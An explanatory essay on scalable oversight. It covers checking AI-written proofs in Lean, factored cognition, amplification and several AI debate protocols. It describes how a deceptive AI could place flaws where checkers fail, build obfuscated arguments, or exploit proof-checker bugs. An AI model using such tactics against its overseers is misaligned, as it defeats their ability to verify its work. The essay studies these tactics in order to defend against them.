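# Can structured proofs make AI reasoning checkable by weaker overseers?

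## The problem of checking reasoning one could not have produced

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer, meaning a person, model or program, can judge work it could not have produced. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer should need far fewer resources than the system it oversees. One proposal is to have the strong system write its argument as a structured proof, a hierarchy in which each step states its claim and premises, and a reader who doubts a step can expand it into smaller ones. The overseer would then check one step at a time without having to take in the whole argument.

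An extreme case of the problem arose on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. This one came without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. No referee can read the written version, which *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts at about 60,000 pages.

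The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or answer for it, and that no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty. Within hours, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checking programs had accepted the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities have much better evidence on whether the proof is correct, but the association has a point about understanding that checking programs cannot resolve. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had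 digested them, and put this one last.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a contrasting case from the same day. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Another expert, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, found with the help of AI models. The form of an argument can matter more than its length, since the 60,000-page argument had a verdict in a day, while the 940-page one had gone months without a public verdict.

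### Finding and checking

Much of the hope for oversight rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this a common theme of the field's proposals. Factoring is a standard example. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 with one multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the difference is enormous, at least with published methods. Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow, and encryption that relies on such gaps warrants some caution. In December 2026, Britain's cyber agency confirmed a new discovery that threatens some encryption now in use, though it did not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,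 separate from Anthropic research*).

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly is the P versus NP question, which Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, still counted as open in November 2026. Most experts expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. This offers limited comfort, because NP includes only problems with quickly checkable solutions by definition, and the theory does not show whether a given argument can be checked that easily.

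Sometimes checking is even harder than producing. Anyone can write a computer program that stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Similarly, the claim that 8,053 is prime is harder to check than the factorization, because no single multiplication shows it. The obvious check is to divide by all 24 primes up to 89. The overseer can deal with both problems by being selective about what it accepts. It can refuse a program if it cannot confirm that the program stops, and ask for a plainer one. It can also ask for a certificate of primality, a short list of numbers that lets it confirm with a few calculations that 8,053 is prime. Structured proofs extend this demand to arguments in general by requiring the author to supply the work in a form the overseer can check.

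The demand is harder to meet for long arguments. A factorization has one place to look for a mistake, while a proof of a thousand steps has at least a thousand, and one mistake is enough to invalidate it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026) that the AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and that a sign error led to the retraction of three of them. A reader also has to remember definitions and conditions across hundreds of pages, because a step that looks fine alone may violate a condition set much earlier. Even then, failing to find a mistake does not show that there is none.

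### Four ways of breaking an argument up

Hierarchical proofs are the oldest of the methods and the easiest to illustrate. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small theorem as a test case: the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A structured proof might go as follows.

1. p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), for every x.
2. (x − 1)² is never negative, because it is a square.
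3. x + 1 is not negative, because x ≥ −1.
4. By steps 1, 2 and 3, p(x) is a product of two numbers that are not negative, so it is not negative itself.

A reader who doubts step 1 can open it and find the multiplication written out, while other readers can skip it. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has urged mathematicians since the 1990s to write proofs this way. Splitting a claim into sub-claims, and those into further sub-claims, produces a decomposition tree. Its leaves are the claims an overseer can judge directly. Granularity is the size of the steps the overseer checks separately.

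Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq take this splitting to the lowest level, which David Hilbert described about a century ago. In the version given in Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of such rules and foundations. People could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that the task is left to a computer. A small part of the software, called the kernel, does the final checking, and users have to trust it. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in the assistant's language is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it.

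Factored cognition extends this splitting to tasks with no formal rules. A person gets a question and perhaps fifteen minutes, passes sub-questions on to other people, and uses their replies to answer, so nobody sees more than a fragment of the task. Factored verification uses the same arrangement to check a finished answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to determine from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has violated. A factored check might give each worker one document and one rule. This should catch an offence that sits on a single page, but it is much less clear that it would catch one that appears only when somebody adds up payments from fifty pages.

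In debate, two AI systems argue about a claim before a weaker judge. Each looks for the weakest part of the other's case and attacks it, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can only ask it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and model judges in experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a faulty step that neither side can find with reasonable effort.

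### Three questions about any argument

*Is each step valid?* Bastounis and colleagues also give a faulty proof of the polynomial theorem, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorization is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The theorem is still true, so an overseer who tested only the conclusion would have accepted a bad argument. When a user asked ChatGPT to write this faulty argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore checked the theorem and the steps in the Lean file, but not the user's steps.

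Every step in an argument can be correct without the steps together proving the conclusion. Suppose someone proves that p(x) is not negative between −1 and 0, proves the same for every x from 1 upward, and concludes that it holds for all x ≥ −1. Both steps are correct, but neither covers the values between 0 and 1, and a checker who sees only one of the steps cannot notice the gap. The usual remedy is to add a step stating that the cases cover everything, and to check that step as well. Proof assistants require this. When people or models each see only a fragment, whoever designs the task has to make sure that one of them is assigned to check this step.

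An overseer needs to know whether a proof's conclusion is the one they asked for. For a formal proof, this requires statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement says the same thing as the informal claim. Buzzard's post on Xena gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version looks right, and Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement (barring a bug), but a mistake that made the statement too easy would let a worthless proof through. Some formal code doesn't state the main claim at all. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it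 did.

These questions require different kinds of checking. For the Riemann proof, programs checked whether the steps were valid and how they joined. People had to check fidelity, but only a few were needed because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already had a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other problems can require more human checking. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and somebody has to read those lines before a proof of the statement would tell us much about the conjecture.

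### Three kinds of weaker overseer

Only people know what they wanted, so in the end people must judge fidelity. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, builds on this by having the program check the long proof and the human check the short statement. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) has a similar scheme for code, in which a reviewer who cannot judge every change judges the decisions and contracts that the changes must respect, which are shorter, more stable and far fewer. But people have limited time. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that human attention filters good mathematics from bad, and that releasing 722 manuscripts at once overwhelms it. People are also open to persuasion. In the consultancy experiments with human judges, many of the errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

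A smaller model reads ordinary language and can check ten thousand steps without tiring. But it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the argument, or lack knowledge that the check requires. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) suggests that the checker's size matters less than one might expect on some tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models of the same size from different families caught each other's errors as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, which requires recalling facts without a list of options, a larger capability lead for the checker correlated with better error detection (0.63). There was no significant trend on grade-school mathematics problems. These tests covered single answers, and the results may well differ for a chain of dependent steps.

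A simple program, such as a kernel, applies fixed rules, so nobody can flatter it or wear it down. But it cannot judge what a statement is for, and it can only check arguments written in its own formal language. Its record so far is very good. Aaronson observed in November 2026 that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. This record doesn't show that a tired referee or a small language model would seldom err, even when checking steps that are just as small.

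### What would count as success

A useful overseer must keep both misses (faulty steps it accepts) and false alarms (sound steps it rejects) low. A study that reports only one of these rates cannot settle whether a method works, because an overseer could avoid every miss by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by accepting everything.

Checking must also take a manageable amount of work, even when the overseer is a machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The total work also includes any extra effort the author needs to make the steps small, which may exceed the work of checking them.

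The hardest requirement is that checking still works when the author wants to mislead. A checker that misses 2 percent of mistakes will catch nearly all the honest ones, because they are not placed to avoid it. A deceptive author can look for the kind of step where the checker tends to fail and put the flaw there. The checker's reliability then depends on its miss rate on the worst step the author can find, rather than its average miss rate. Kernels have this weakness too. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining bugs to prove something false, though he saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof.

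Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has long dealt with this situation. It pairs a powerful, untrusted prover with a weak verifier, whose checks must limit the probability that a false claim passes, whatever the prover does. If a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing them all. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies the idea to a person who questions a single model. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, each with such a limit, and not on how convincing the model sounds. For a mathematical check, a proof can establish the limit. For a check by a human reader or a small model, somebody has to measure it, and the measurement is of little use unless the test arguments come from an author that was trying to get a flaw past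 that reader or model.

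## Splitting a claim into sub-claims, and the flaw nobody can find

An argument can be checked in small steps only if someone can split it into them. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought reasoning in general could be split this way. Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought made the case at length in a 2018 talk. In his version of factored cognition, each worker has a notepad and a budget to divide among sub-questions. A worker asked for 47 × 36 can ask others for 47 × 30 and 47 × 6, then add the replies. Workers can also pass on references to texts too long to copy, such as books.

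This arrangement can run any algorithm a computer can run. So if it fails on some problem, Stuhlmüller argued, it must be because people working on short tasks could not come up with the right algorithm. His example of a hard problem is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who reaches it has already solved many easier problems and learned concepts along the way. People with fifteen minutes each would have to replace all of that with written instructions, and Stuhlmüller was not entirely sure how they could. This gap is serious because an AI's argument may rest on concepts the system took a whole training run to learn.

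Trees of sub-questions can also grow far too large for anyone to work through, so Christiano's plan was to have models imitate them. In his method, iterated amplification, a model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A person then answers harder questions with that model's help, a new model learns to imitate the two together, and so on. Each round adds a level to the imitated tree. This appeals to people concerned with safety because a bad outcome would have to result from steps that people had endorsed, though Stuhlmüller called this far from a guarantee.

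### One path through the tree

Debate requires the judge to see much less of the tree. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They never list every consideration, because one broken point is enough to lose. The judge therefore sees a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf. If a strong opponent chose that path and still lost, that is evidence that the other branches are sound too. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

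Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many fall in each half, and answers 97 up to 512 and 76 above it. Bob, who can count them, disputes the 76. Alice splits it into 38 primes from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024, and Bob disputes the second figure. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, say 1,003, which Alice has counted as prime. Bob points out that it is 17 × 59. The judge only has to do ten additions and one multiplication. A judge who checked one number at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error.

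The same procedure could apply to a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Suppose Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. She has then accepted everything before it, so she cannot move her objection to another step when she starts losing. The two sides narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge may have to assess without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this, and they left it to experiments to show whether people can do it.

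Rafael Harth later based an idealized version of the game on mathematical proof. In his model, an explanation of a claim is a list of statements, the last of which says that the others together imply the claim. Anyone who accepts the whole list must therefore accept the claim. If a proof by cases leaves out some values, for example, the last statement is false. Bob picks any statement, and Alice either explains it in the same way or stops. If she stops, she wins only if the judge can confidently verify that statement.

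Harth then asked which true answers Alice can always defend. He began with the set of statements the judge can verify directly, then repeatedly added every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the set. He proved that Alice can always defend exactly the answers that enter the set at some stage. In ideal debate, she can therefore defend any claim that has a structured proof whose leaves the judge can verify.

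Amplification has no such guarantee, because its workers have to find the split themselves. For example, the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on asking whether one can use any finite list of primes to construct a prime missing from it. Few people who do not know the proof would think to ask this, but a debater who knows the proof can present it.

Harth's theorem doesn't show that a false answer must lose. To argue that it must, Harth assumes that every explanation of a false claim contains at least one false statement, and that Bob can always identify one. Bob can then follow false statements down to a leaf.

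### What the PSPACE result assumes

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about how far debate could reach. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If one system gives this program an answer to check, the program can settle problems in NP. If two systems debate in front of it, for a number of turns that may also grow polynomially, it can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each such problem there is a judge program H for which the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

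∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge sides with her. Go shows why this is powerful. Working out who wins a turn-limited game under perfect play is a problem in PSPACE and may require searching an astronomical number of positions. But if two perfect players play one game, a novice who knows the rules can tell the answer from the score.

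The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob play optimally, with unlimited computing power to find their best moves. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy, and described the hope that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest as "far from a solid argument".

"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment with models, which came close to meeting the assumption. A judge program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. However, both debaters chose their pixels by searching possible moves with full access to the judge. Such a search is feasible for six pixels but not for a long proof.

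### Trials with human debaters

Debates between people were less encouraging. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials the team ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. Both knew more physics than the judge. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or change the subject.

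The team responded with stricter rules. In every round, each debater gave an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objected to parts of the other's argument. The next round covered only one disputed objection, and the judge decided the debate based on the final round.

Short claims turned out to be ambiguous, and the dishonest debater could exploit this. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside, the debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill over only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could defend whichever step the opponent attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

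The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. This is easy to arrange with AI systems, but nobody can copy a person, so the trials needed substitutes, such as returning to the earlier round when an answer came as a surprise. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. This result, too, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

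### An error that neither side can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a dishonest strategy that the improved rules did not stop. Dishonest debaters could often construct an obfuscated argument, which left the honest debater knowing that the conclusion was false but not which step was wrong. This happened even though the team was by then screening its judges, who had to get all five questions on a critical-reasoning test right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful people who were not physicists.

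Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes, which are extremely hard to find. The honest debater presents a quick test showing that the number is composite (the product of smaller numbers) without finding its factors, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. In a slightly tightened version of the example, she picks some X smaller than the number's square root and claims that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none lies between X and the square root. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could identify the false one each time the range was split further would be able to factor RSA-2048. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can say that the reliability proof also contains an error that she can't find.

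Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding an error in the reliability proof would be much easier than factoring the number, so if nobody had found one, that would count in the proof's favour.

They also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false claim F. Someone defending F picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. To defend A, they pick another such statement B, and claim "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. "A implies F" can be split the same way. After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 leaves, one of which is false.

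This tree has as many leaves as the one in the prime-counting debate, where Bob found the false leaf in ten moves because he could count the primes in any range. But an opponent who doesn't know whether A, B and the other statements in this tree are true has to guess at every level, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf.

The physics arguments looked more ordinary. The dishonest debater would pick a relevant sub-claim that was probably true if her answer was right, and about as likely to be true as false if her answer was wrong. She would then argue for that sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, she was either defending something true or had collected so many false assumptions that almost anything followed from them. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

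Under the original rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw, so the honest debater lost when she could not find the flaw in a dishonest argument. If an argument instead failed whenever the opponent insisted that it had a flaw somewhere, she would lose whenever she needed a long argument of her own, because a dishonest opponent can insist on that too. Whether the long argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees one debater who calls it reliable and another who says it probably contains an error, and any step the judge examines is very likely to be fine.

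Honest arguments in the trials got long. Barnes and Christiano's examples had around 30 claims with less than half the tree written out. At the leaves, the debaters barely disagreed. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. Judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for people chosen for not knowing much physics.

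The trials are weaker evidence for obfuscated arguments than the construction in logic, which proves that such arguments exist. Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team had written a number of obfuscated arguments, looked them over, and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general, but had not robustly shown that a debater always could. Better honest debaters might also have found arguments that relied on several independent lines of evidence, which a single error would not overturn. How often a model could build a convincing obfuscated argument about a practical question remained open.

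### How much of the tree still needs checking

In theory, debate can settle far fewer questions when the debaters' computing power is limited. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the checker may also use random choices. In practice, the whole argument must be short enough for a debater to write down.

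*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows how a hidden flaw can erase the work saved by splitting a claim into sub-claims. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps that only the AI can judge, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. Writing out the full argument takes a million steps. If the opponent can point to the bad step, the AI only has to write out its own 1,000 steps and expand that one, for a total of about 2,000. But the AI may include steps whose truth neither side knows. If exactly one of these is wrong, the opponent can't tell which to expand and has to check them all, so the work goes back up to a million steps.

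This problem is less damaging for structured proofs than it sounds. Barnes and Christiano point out that elaborate debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check every step. Both debaters can write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can go through them line by line. An obfuscated argument still has a false leaf or a faulty inference, so a checker that examines every step can catch the flaw, provided it judges each step correctly. However, the overseer can no longer trust an enormous tree after seeing only one path through it.

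The problem also affects amplification, even though amplification involves no opponent. In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader asked why, and one author replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split into questions the model cannot answer. Suppose a model splits the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime into a thousand questions, each about whether a particular range contains a factor. "Almost certainly not" is a reasonable answer to each one, but a person who combines the answers carelessly will conclude that the number is prime. A good split can produce a tree that looks just as reasonable, and telling the two apart may require unpacking the whole tree.

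Another commenter suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because similar approaches have usually turned out messy, and this is hard to demonstrate to someone without that experience. The same commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments. The authors said they had not tested this systematically.

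A more practical suggestion was for both debaters to write out detailed arguments beforehand, in language the judge can understand, and quote from each other's text during the debate. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported sentence. The authors replied that this works, and is close to how they would expect to run debate in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

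One reader doubted that the approach would help with most bad arguments, because people with opposed worldviews start from different assumptions and will not agree that each step is valid. This problem is separate from that of a hidden flaw. Splitting may well show two people which assumption divides them, but it cannot make a judge accept that assumption.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or if it would remain correct unless it had many flaws. They believed many important decisions have no justification of either kind. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue each case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras,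 2025) proposed a debate protocol designed to avoid the problem.

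## When a single bad step can be found cheaply

The obfuscated arguments in Barnes and Christiano's trials worked because neither debater could find the faulty step with a reasonable amount of work. When one debater can find it, the judge has little left to do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol for that situation, which limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

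### A judge who reads one step

Alice writes out every step of her argument. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T.

The motivating example is an AI that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in contracts and laws have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters. Paying lawyers to read each draft in full would make training far too expensive, so under this protocol a lawyer rules on one disputed passage.

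Human judgments vary, so the paper also has a version in which Alice predicts them. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. For each study, Alice states the probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods, say 75 percent. If Bob objects, the question goes to several raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. This version needs few human judgments only if small errors in many probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. The number of judgments grows with K², where K is the factor by which the conclusion can magnify those errors. In a T-step argument, K can be as large as T, and the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T.

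*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and each step combines two earlier results. Bob needs log₂ s bits to point to one of s steps. The judge then reads the disputed result and the two it depends on, which are one bit each. For a million steps, the total is 23 bits. Pointing to one of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof would take 25 bits for the pointer alone.

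The protocol reduces the judge's work but not the machines'. Bob can find the flaw because Alice has to write her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and because Bob can, by assumption, predict what that person would say about each step. The protocol cannot handle an argument that is too long for Alice to write out this way.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In the prover-estimator debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low, says which, and splits that sub-claim in turn. At each level, she gains points if Bob's new estimates for the parts of a claim imply that his earlier estimate for the whole was wrong in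 the direction she named, and loses points if they imply it was wrong in the other direction. At the last level, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice splits the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime into ten claims, each ruling out a different range for its smaller factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten is false, but each looks equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. To gain points, Alice would have to name a range for which 90 percent is too high or too low. She cannot find the factor either, so on average she gains nothing.

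But Bob can use the same answer against a sound argument. If the number were prime, all ten claims would be true, and a dishonest Bob could still say that exactly one was false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, but each of his ten estimates would be off by only 10 percentage points, and Alice can pursue only one of them. Splitting the claims again could reduce the error in each estimate to 1 point.

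An honest Alice therefore needs a stable way to split her claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. In the example with ten ranges, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is at least 10.

If Alice uses ρ-stable splits and can answer every sub-claim correctly, her average score in a debate of depth d is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, even when her splits are unstable. The protocol therefore tends to err by rejecting sound arguments, because it cannot distinguish some of them from obfuscated ones.

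The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which has to be fixed first. Bob's size in the proof can also grow in proportion to 8 to the power q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the theory assumes that q is a small constant.

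The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. Three people who are now co-authors found and fixed the error.

There is little experimental evidence. *When Debate Fails* reports what Guan and Hou call the first end-to-end test of the protocol. They trained language models to play it on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but the results were discouraging.

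### How sensitive a conclusion may be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bets with a random draw. In its example, an AI agent doing social science research claims that a statistical assumption is justified. The judge will believe this if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Before the debate, everyone agrees on this majority rule for combining the sub-claims, on a depth d, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive a split may be.

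1. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers do not lead to her original answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the split is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
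5. After d rounds, a human judges the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the human agrees with her answer to it.

Bob's calculation in step 3 uses fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them at once would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

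minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the tᵢ in each sensitive block sum to at least 1.

At the correct answers, this number is the same as the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable.

Bob draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a wrong answer. Alice then has to defend that false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the chance of catching her is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If n is the length of the question, O(ρᵈ log n) repetitions are enough to catch her almost certainly.

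In the majority vote, suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support her claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. Li and colleagues do the calculation in fractions. The two thirds that Alice counts must include false entries amounting to at least one sixth of all the papers, so a random draw from those two thirds finds a false entry with a probability of at least 1/4, and ρ is 4.

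If every split is like this, a tree of depth 3 has 99³ = 970,299 leaves, but one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running 64 debates would catch it about 63 percent of the time, and 293 would catch it 99 percent of the time. Each debate uses one human judgment. Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but he doesn't need an opinion on any of them.

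Alice must also be able to answer all the sub-claims she lists and find a tree whose splits stay within the limit. If she can, she wins every debate by being honest. Bob's instructions work against any strategy she might choose and on each individual question. In these respects the result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate.

However, the theorem assumes that the human judge's verdict on a leaf is always correct. If the judge mistakenly rejected 2 percent of sound leaves, an honest Alice would lose about 6 of the 293 debates, and a liar might lose only about 10. A single loss would no longer prove that Alice lied. To tell an honest Alice from a liar, the judge would need to know her own error rate and run many more debates.

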